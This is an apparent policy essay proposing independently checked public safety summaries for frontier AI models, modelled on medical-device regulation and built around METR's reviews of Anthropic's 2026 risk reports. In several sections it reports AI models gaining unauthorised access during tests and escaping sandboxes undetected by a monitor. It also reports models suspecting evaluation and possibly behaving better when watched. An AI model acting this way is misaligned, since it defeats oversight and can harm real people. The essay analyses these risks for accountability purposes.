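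In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like licensing in practice. The FDA has to publish its reasons when it approves a device, but this framework includes no public summary, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

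### Why the developers write the reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. So it writes a report and lets outside evaluators see more than the public does. It hopes to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

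The worry about leaks is reasonable, because anyone who holds a developer's secrets, including an evaluator, becomes a target. In August 2026 METR, the nonprofit that has done most of the outside reviews of Anthropic's reports, disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

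A developer can also be franker than its critics expect, as Anthropic was in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its previous report, published in February.

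Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he concludes that the company revealed a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He adds the condition that the company isn't silently omitting the worst, which readers of the public version can't check.

An outside reviewer who compared the public and private versions could partly check it. But that reviewer probably wouldn't have found the gap in the filters in February, because Anthropic hadn't noticed it. Comparing the two versions can't reveal a problem that appears in neither, as with PIP's breast implants.

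### METR's earlier reviews

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and investigates how developers manage them. It has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports in 2025, with a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR liked the arrangement but warned that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review.

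The next review, in March 2026, is the closest thing in AI to the validation of an SSCP. METR (2026) read the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed both the company's argument and the redactions for the public version. It found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. That section covers the danger that AI will speed up AI development faster than people can manage. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, among other problems.

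The February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic only summarised. In an updated version of that review, METR (2026) states that it did not examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. METR therefore did something close to validation in March but not in May, and a reader would have to go through the scope notes to find this out.

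### The August report and what METR could see

Anthropic's August report covers February to July 2026 and is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of it, notes that two of the four risk ratings went up, though neither rose above "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it than before because the best tests had become too easy for the models and so revealed little. The report also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, which may catch errors but is not independent.

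METR reviewed two parts of the report on very different terms. The first covered misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the data behind it. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

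METR had far more information for the second review, which covered automated research. It was also producing its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was published on the same day as the review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work, which lasted from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI.

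That is about 1,100 hours of work (2.5 people × 11 weeks × 40 hours). The median fee for validating an SSCP might pay for nine hours. The comparison is slightly too favorable to METR, because the notified body already knows the file, and METR was conducting a whole investigation as well as checking a report.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR got more access than it expected but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems.

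METR also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Many outsiders would have liked to know the answer, and a company that can end part of an inspection has considerable influence over what the inspectors find.

### Where the report understated matters

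In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private wording was less definite. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

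The public sentence agreed with the central estimate, so a reviewer who only matched figures would have passed it. But it left out the company's own view that the true number might be above two, so a reader would have thought the question was settled. A careful notified body should catch this kind of omission in an SSCP. METR could catch it only because it had both versions.

California probably couldn't do much about a sentence like this. The attorney general would have to show that the sentence was materially misleading, and Anthropic could reply that it had reported its best estimate in good faith.

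METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with the company on substance. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a firmer view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't speaking for the review. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

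Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two sides therefore agreed more on the conclusion than on the reasons for it. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, which gives a company a stronger incentive to be careful than SB 53 does.

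### What Anthropic redacted

In the assessment, METR mainly concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was free to publish this and its other high-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

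Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

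How much this matters depends on how far the public evidence can support the conclusion alone. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score:

| Analysis of the index | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
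| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

From these figures alone, a reader could conclude that progress had nearly tripled in speed or that its speed had hardly changed. Other evidence led METR to favour a figure of about two, but METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The problem is worse for predictions. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone deciding how urgently to act, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different view.

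Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. A company might keep such details secret to avoid speeding up an AI race or to stay ahead of its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how many of the redactions served only the second purpose.

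Device regulators can more easily publish safety evidence without revealing trade secrets. The secret part of an implant is usually how the company makes it, and the public mostly needs to know how patients fared, so the FDA can remove the manufacturing details and publish the clinical results. In research on AI acceleration, the evidence about the risk is also the commercial secret, because explaining why progress has sped up comes close to explaining how to speed it up.

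Companies can take part in an outside risk assessment without heavy redaction, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risk that AI agents inside these companies could escape control. METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This was probably easier because a competitor gains less from learning how an agent might escape than from learning why training has improved.

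### How Anthropic chose METR and who paid

Anthropic chose its own evaluator. Its published criteria include expertise in testing frontier models and independence, meaning that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent evaluators when they signed what Anthropic calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but each company can apparently pick its own.

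METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, which avoids the most obvious weakness of notified bodies, whose clients pay them. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR has other funding, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

METR still needs access from Anthropic, and it admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

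SE Gyges, a blogger, thinks such precautions are far from enough, and argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

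Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't remove its supervisors and they are backed by a regulator's powers.

The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it looks weaker now than when Gyges made it in September. METR had already found one of the company's conclusions inadequately supported, and in November it publicly objected to the wording of another report, which friendly reviewers don't usually do. But the November review doesn't resolve the point about authority, because METR could publish its objections only on terms Anthropic had agreed to.

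Anthropic widened METR's access in October, before the November review appeared. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

### How close this comes to validation

The two arrangements differ in more than who pays:

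| | A notified body and an SSCP | METR and the August report |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The manufacturer, from a list of designated bodies | Anthropic, with no official list |
| What it checks | Whether the summary matches the full file | Whether the company's argument is right, and in one case how the public and private wording differed |
| When | Before publication, for the riskiest devices | About 10 and 12 weeks after publication |
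| Power to force a correction | It can withhold the certificate | None |
| What it publishes about its check | Almost nothing | A review, which the company can redact |

The last row reflects well on METR, which, unlike notified bodies, published its objections and the reasons for them. Readers can therefore judge whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was a serious fault or a minor one.

The main weakness is timing. METR's team started work at Anthropic two days before the August report came out, and its review of the section on automated research appeared 83 days after the report. By then, journalists and officials had read the more reassuring version, and many probably never saw the correction. Brinsa makes the related complaint that if each model helps build the next, a delay in telling the public may leave no time for anyone to act.

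Readers also can't assume that METR has compared the rest of the report with the private version. Its published reviews cover the sections on misalignment and automated research, but not the chemical and biological sections, which include the account of the missing filters.

Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full evidence and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then read what the company redacted without the company's permission. Members of Congress would need experts to interpret the material, and some of the best-qualified people outside the company work at METR and are bound by the redactions.

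## Designing a checked public summary for a frontier AI model

Researchers were comparing AI oversight with the FDA's before any outsider had reviewed a developer's risk report. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, proposed that the most capable models should need regulators' approval and that developers should have to prove their models are safe. It wanted regulators to examine the most important evidence themselves and companies to pay for this through compulsory fees. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, focused more on information. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that approval rules make companies produce evidence that nobody would otherwise have.

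Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell were more doubtful. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the two argue that simply copying FDA approval would work poorly for frontier AI, for four reasons. It is hard to say what the regulated product is. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. The harms can spread to people who never used the product. And many companies help build and deploy a model.

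Some of these objections to licensing matter less for a summary. A regulator that licenses models has to decide how much risk is too much, while a checker only has to decide whether the company has described its evidence fairly. The first problem remains, because a summary also has to be about something definite. AI Now's point raises another difficulty. Companies give the FDA evidence because they can't sell without approval, so a summary scheme with no power over releases would need another way to make developers hand over the file.

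All three works are mainly about approval and oversight, not the document the public reads. The best-known format for that document is the "model card", which came from within machine learning. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in 2019 as a short account of what a model is for and how well it performs. Developers write model cards themselves, and nobody has to check them. If anyone has proposed the SSED or SSCP format for frontier AI, the proposal isn't well known. Anyone designing such a summary would have to work out each choice from device practice.

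### What triggers a summary

A device manufacturer needs a summary when it applies to sell a device. The equivalent point for an AI model is its release, but a developer can use a model internally for months before then. A scheme that required summaries only at release would not have covered the unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2 in its August risk report. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

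Device law offers little guidance on unreleased models, because a heart valve does no harm before it is sold, while an unreleased model may already be writing code on the company's own systems. A company should therefore also have to produce a summary when it uses a model widely in-house. This summary could go to a regulator first, since revealing a secret model tells competitors what the company is working on.

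Updates are harder. The Sprint Fidelis lead showed what can go wrong when a change gets no new summary. A developer left to decide which changes are major would probably count very few, so the rules should list them:

- a new model, or further training that lifts test scores past a limit fixed beforehand
- looser safeguards
- access for a new group of users
- new powers, such as acting on the open internet without a person's approval.

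This list also helps with Carpenter and Ezell's question about what the product is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. One summary could cover both, as one SSCP can cover a family of implants, if the company states for every result which version it tested and which safeguards were on.

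### Who drafts, who checks and who pays

The developer should write the draft, because it ran most of the tests and nobody else could produce an account by release day. The main danger, as with device summaries, is that the company will leave something out. A fixed template helps, especially if it has lines for results the company would prefer to skip, because a blank next to "Incidents" is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a 186-page report.

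Unlike a notified body, the checker of an AI summary wouldn't already be studying the full file. It could be a nonprofit such as METR, a government body or a commercial auditor, but it would need a legal right to the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, doesn't have that right, so a developer can refuse it access, whereas a heart valve manufacturer can't withhold a new valve from its notified body's review. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in Whitehall. Two months later the institute did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

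The FDA's arrangement for paying checkers is the best one to copy, because companies pay fees but can't choose who checks them. AI developers could pay into a common fund, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed compulsory fees would allow, and a public body could assign each developer a checker from a list. A developer then couldn't reward a lenient checker by hiring it again. An assignment might last about three years, since changing checkers too often would waste what each has learned about a company's systems.

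### What the check covers

A notified body judges the device as well as its summary, whereas an AI developer judges its own product. A checker who only compared the AI summary with the developer's other documents would therefore be approving that self-assessment.

The summary should also have a section for outside experts who disagree, like the SSED's heading for the advisory panel. The checker should trace a sample of results back to the raw records, because the company's file may contain honest mistakes.

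On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August, while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. A summary written on 31 July would have matched the company's file but left out the fourth incident.

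Anthropic, not METR, found the error, because it had to get its records in order for an outsider. A count of the checker's corrections would miss this benefit of checking. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as serious. No human checker could repeat that search, but one could test it by hiding a few invented incidents among the transcripts and checking whether the search finds them.

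### What may be withheld

AI developers have three different reasons to withhold something, and one rule for all of them would be either too loose or too strict.

- **Misuse.** A working method for getting past a biology filter should stay secret for as long as it works. The summary can still record that testers found one.
- **Security.** The same goes for details that would help someone steal the model or tamper with its monitoring.
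- **Competition.** Training methods and forecasts of progress can stay secret for a fixed period, perhaps a year, after which the company publishes them or explains why not.

The FDA must wait six years before using one company's data to approve another company's device, which is a loose precedent for the time limit. AI secrets probably lose their value much faster.

The summary should mark each omission and give the reason for it, which an SSED does not do. The checker should also state whether the conclusion depends on the withheld material, as METR was free to do. The list of things that may be withheld should never include the company's rating or any result that contradicts that rating.

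These rules would have to be in law or in a contract that the company can't change alone. The contents page of the August report lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the parts of Anthropic's own policy that the company had changed since the previous report. The change may well have been an improvement, but Anthropic could have made it even if it wasn't.

### When it appears and what forces a revision

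METR's longer review of the August report came out 83 days after the report, which is too slow for reviewing a model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 followed 69 days later, on 9 November. An 83-day review of Mythos 5.1 would have appeared two weeks after Mythos 5.2 came out.

Publishing the checked summary on release day is realistic if the checker sees the draft and the test results as they come in. Any section not yet checked could be marked as unchecked, as some SSCPs are, but with thirty days to finish the check instead of the EU's five years.

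The summary should also give the date its evidence ends. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz says that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

After publication, the company should have to correct anything in the summary that becomes wrong or incomplete, as with an SSCP, but much faster. It should have to revise the summary within days of a serious incident, a broken safeguard or an outside test that contradicts the summary.

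When a developer revises a safety assessment, it also has to update the summaries of older models that people still use. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5, roughly the danger that the model would cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions, as "very low". In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", because incidents in security tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers one of these incidents, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. People still using Mythos 5 had at least as much reason to hear about this as people buying Mythos 5.1.

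The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends staged deployment, live monitoring and "recurrent authorization", meaning permission that has to be renewed. A summary could work the same way, lapsing after six months unless the developer and the checker both confirm it. All old versions should stay public, which the EU's guidance doesn't call for.

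### A one-page summary of Claude Mythos 5.2

Public information about Mythos 5.2 is enough to fill in most of a summary. The headings below adapt the FDA's template, replacing "contraindications" with blocked uses and "marketing history" with incidents.

The figures on safeguards, software flaws and Anthropic's sandbox tests come from Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The biology results come from the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The UK institute, AISI, describes its work in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The percentages come from a Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

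| Heading | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Claude Mythos 5.2, made by Anthropic and released on 9 November 2026. Same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2. | Anthropic |
| Intended users | Fable: everyone. Mythos: organisations approved for cybersecurity or biomedical work, and Claude Enterprise customers through the Claude Security product. | Anthropic; Pogorelec |
| Blocked uses | Fable blocks high-risk security tasks, such as writing exploits, and most biology research. An older model answers instead. Mythos has looser limits. | Pogorelec |
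| Change in safeguards | Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. | Pogorelec |
| Cybersecurity ability | Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws. Opus 5.5, with safeguards off: 81.3%. | Pogorelec |
| Biology ability | Below Anthropic's second threshold. Graders estimated that reproducing teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. | Mowshowitz |
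| Behaviour in the developer's tests | Used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. Opus 5.5: 3.3%. Mythos 5: 39%. | Pogorelec |
| Behaviour in outside tests | Considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. In another, 45% of the sandbox escapes it attempted succeeded without an alarm; it refused to try in 64% of runs. | 凤凰网科技 |
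| Incidents with related models | Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in 9 of 43 runs of a UK test. | Anthropic |
| Main uncertainty | The model voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. | Pogorelec |
| Developer's conclusion | The risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour is low. | Pogorelec |
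| Checker's statement | None. Nobody has validated this summary. | |

A page like this is useful even if unchecked, because it puts the 3.1% and the 45% near each other. A reader of the trade press could easily have seen only the good news. Pogorelec's headline mentions less sandbox-breaking, as does Kovacs's (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

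### What a checker would have to verify

The checker could begin by making sure that the file uses risk ratings such as "low" consistently. Anthropic (2026), in a list of corrections to the Mythos 5 system card, records that the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low" when the body of the card had "very low". The mistake made the model look riskier than the company thought, so it was hardly an attempt to play down the risk. The same list corrects the description of a test, because staff had described a change in grading that they hadn't yet made in the published runs. A checker should catch the first error by comparing documents, but catching the second requires looking at how the company actually ran the test.

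Automated research is a harder case for consistency. Mowshowitz objects that the Mythos 5.2 card treats the company's threshold for automated research as not crossed. Only a day after the release, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The two statements could be compatible, since the filing relied on expectations about future models. A member of the public would struggle to work that out, so a checker should make the company present both statements together and explain how they relate.

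To assess the 3.1% figure, the checker would need the number of scenarios, because a percentage alone doesn't show how much chance could have affected it. Two breaches in 65 scenarios and 31 in 1,000 both come to 3.1%. With the Wilson formula that the FDA used for the Shield blood test, the 95% confidence interval is 0.8% to 10.5% for 65 scenarios and 2.2% to 4.4% for 1,000. In either case, the improvement on Mythos 5's 39% is real if the scenarios were the same, but the difference from Opus 5.5's 3.3% is too small to distinguish from chance. The checker would also confirm that Anthropic tested the version it released and that nobody had trained the model on similar scenarios.

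The 3.1% and 45% figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Anthropic's 3.1% is how often the model strayed, while the UK institute's 45% is how often the model's escape attempts succeeded when it was told to try. The institute tested a pre-release model with safeguards off, in the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, with a monitor that saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. If it made an attempt in all the others, it succeeded in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). Earlier models succeeded in less than 15% of the attempts they made. So Mythos 5.2 seems less inclined to break out than Mythos 5 but better at it than older models when it tries. A fair summary has to include both findings, but a developer could leave out the one about ability without saying anything false.

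A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise, so the checker should ask for separate breach rates for runs with and without signs of suspicion. The 3.1% average could hide a much higher rate in the runs without them. Suppose the UK figure of 96% also held in Anthropic's sandbox, and the model broke out only when it wasn't thinking about tests. Every breach would then fall in the remaining 4% of runs, and the rate in those runs would be 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78%. There is no evidence that this happened. The two figures come from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is.

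According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. Different tests and different ways of detecting suspicion could explain a lot of the gap between that figure and the 96%, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

A safety filter is a kind of screening test, so a 55% fall in blocked requests is a 55% fall in positive results. Suppose the old filter blocked 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 4,500 of the same requests. If the new filter still blocks all 100 dangerous requests, users benefit because it has only stopped blocking harmless ones. If it blocks only 60, then 40 dangerous requests got an answer. The fall is 55% in both cases, so the checker would want to know how many harmful requests got through each filter before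 accepting that the two are equally robust.

The summary should leave out some material. For example, Anthropic cites an unnamed security firm, which reported that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the bugs Mythos found. Nobody can check a claim from an unnamed firm, and it would probably count as promotion under the EU's guidance.

### Four formats compared

The costs in this table are rough estimates, based on about 200 hours to validate one model's summary at €300 an hour, the same guessed rate as for notified bodies.

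| Format | Cost of checking | Speed | Independence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report alone | None | Ready on release day | None | A bad result is missing or softened, and nobody can tell |
| Developer's summary, validated by a checker | About €60,000 | Release day, if the checker sees the file early | Moderate; depends on who chooses and pays the checker | A faithful summary of weak evidence |
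| Developer's report beside a separate published review | About €330,000 for a review like METR's longest | Usually weeks or months later | Free to disagree, but often dependent on the developer for access | The review comes too late or with its best evidence blacked out |
| Assessment written by the regulator | Highest, since the regulator needs permanent staff | Months; the FDA aims for 180 days of its own review time | Strongest, though open to political and industry pressure | Slow to appear, then out of date, as with Essure |

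A separate review can be published at the same time as the developer's own account. On 23 October 2026 Anthropic published its account of the UK testing incident alongside an independent report, so readers could compare the two. But this was 80 days after the UK institute had first reported the incident. Waiting is acceptable when the purpose is to understand a past incident, but much less so when people are deciding whether to use a model.

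The second and third formats work well together. A validated summary would be published with every release, and the validation would catch omissions and mismatches. A separate review, once or twice a year, would assess whether the company's reasoning is sound. The combined cost is small for companies of this size. A regulator's own assessment makes most sense where the regulator can block a release. Without that power, it would spend months writing an opinion on a product that people are already using, probably with less access to evidence than the FDA has.

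### Objections

**Frontier AI has no agreed safety endpoints.** A heart valve trial can count deaths and strokes, but no one agrees on what to count for a model that might help someone build a weapon. Carpenter and Ezell's point about unknown probabilities suggests this won't change soon. Mowshowitz complains about this problem in the Mythos 5.2 card, where the biology scores went up, Anthropic decided they weren't high enough to cross the next threshold, and readers couldn't tell what score would have crossed it.

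A summary can require a developer to commit to endpoints, though it can't settle what they should be. The template could ask for the threshold, the date the company set it, and the result, and allow "no threshold set" as an answer. Guardant set no goal for finding advanced adenomas, and a reader of the Shield SSED can see that. Developers would be tempted to choose easy thresholds, or to move them. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for both automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. A change can be justified, especially when a test has become too easy, but the summary should show the old and new thresholds and give the result against both.

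A checker who needed two months for each model could not keep up with releases that come weeks apart. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, and the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026) is dated 22 September, three weeks after the card for Mythos 5.1.

Much of the evidence carries over, though. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biology and chemistry tests, and the company referred back to the August risk report for the model's overall alignment rating. A short summary of what has changed, similar to what the FDA accepts for panel-track supplements, may be enough for a model like this. It should state which results come from an older model. Small changes can add up, however, as they did with pacemakers and defibrillators. A complete new summary every six months would limit this risk, even if no single update seemed to need one.

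AI has too few qualified checkers. Europe ran short of notified bodies, and far fewer people can do this work for AI. If five developers each released six models a year, reviewing all 30 at the length of METR's investigation of automated research would take 33,000 hours, or about 19 full-time staff. Validating 30 summaries at 200 hours each would take 6,000 hours, or three to four full-time staff.

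Those numbers are manageable, even if 200 hours is only half what is needed. Finding independent checkers is harder, because many of the best candidates already work for the developers, own shares in them or might want a job there. A government could start with the largest developers and the most dangerous abilities, and accept that the first checkers will miss things. It should not make validation compulsory before the checkers exist, because the EU's experience suggests this would lead to queues, extensions and unchecked documents.

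The risk that details would help misuse is a good reason to keep the file secret, but a weaker reason not to publish a summary, which can report that a filter failed without explaining how. Some conclusions are still sensitive. If a summary stated that one model gives much more useful biology advice than its competitors, attackers would know which one to try. But developers already publish comparisons of this kind, and a general statement that a model is dangerous also warns governments and customers to be careful. The bigger risk is probably the checker, which gives attackers another target. Checkers could reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and taking no copies, but this would make them more dependent on the company they are checking.

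A checked summary can accurately report weak evidence. A checker can confirm that a company found a breach rate of 3.1% and rates the risk as low, but the rating may still be wrong because the model detected the test and behaved differently. Validation can make this worse if readers take the checker's name to mean that someone independent thinks the model is safe. That mistake would matter more than with an SSCP, because the summary may be the only thing anyone outside the company has assessed.

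The template can expose some of the weakness. It could include narrower questions about uncertainty than the FDA's does: what result would have changed the rating, which tests the model probably recognised as tests, and what the developer would most like to know but couldn't find out. Anthropic has shown that a developer can answer questions like these by listing, among the limitations in its August report, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

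The checker's statement also needs careful wording, such as: "We compared this summary with the developer's evidence and found that it matches. We did not assess whether the model is safe." A marketing department would prefer "independently validated," but readers could take that to mean the checker had found the model safe.
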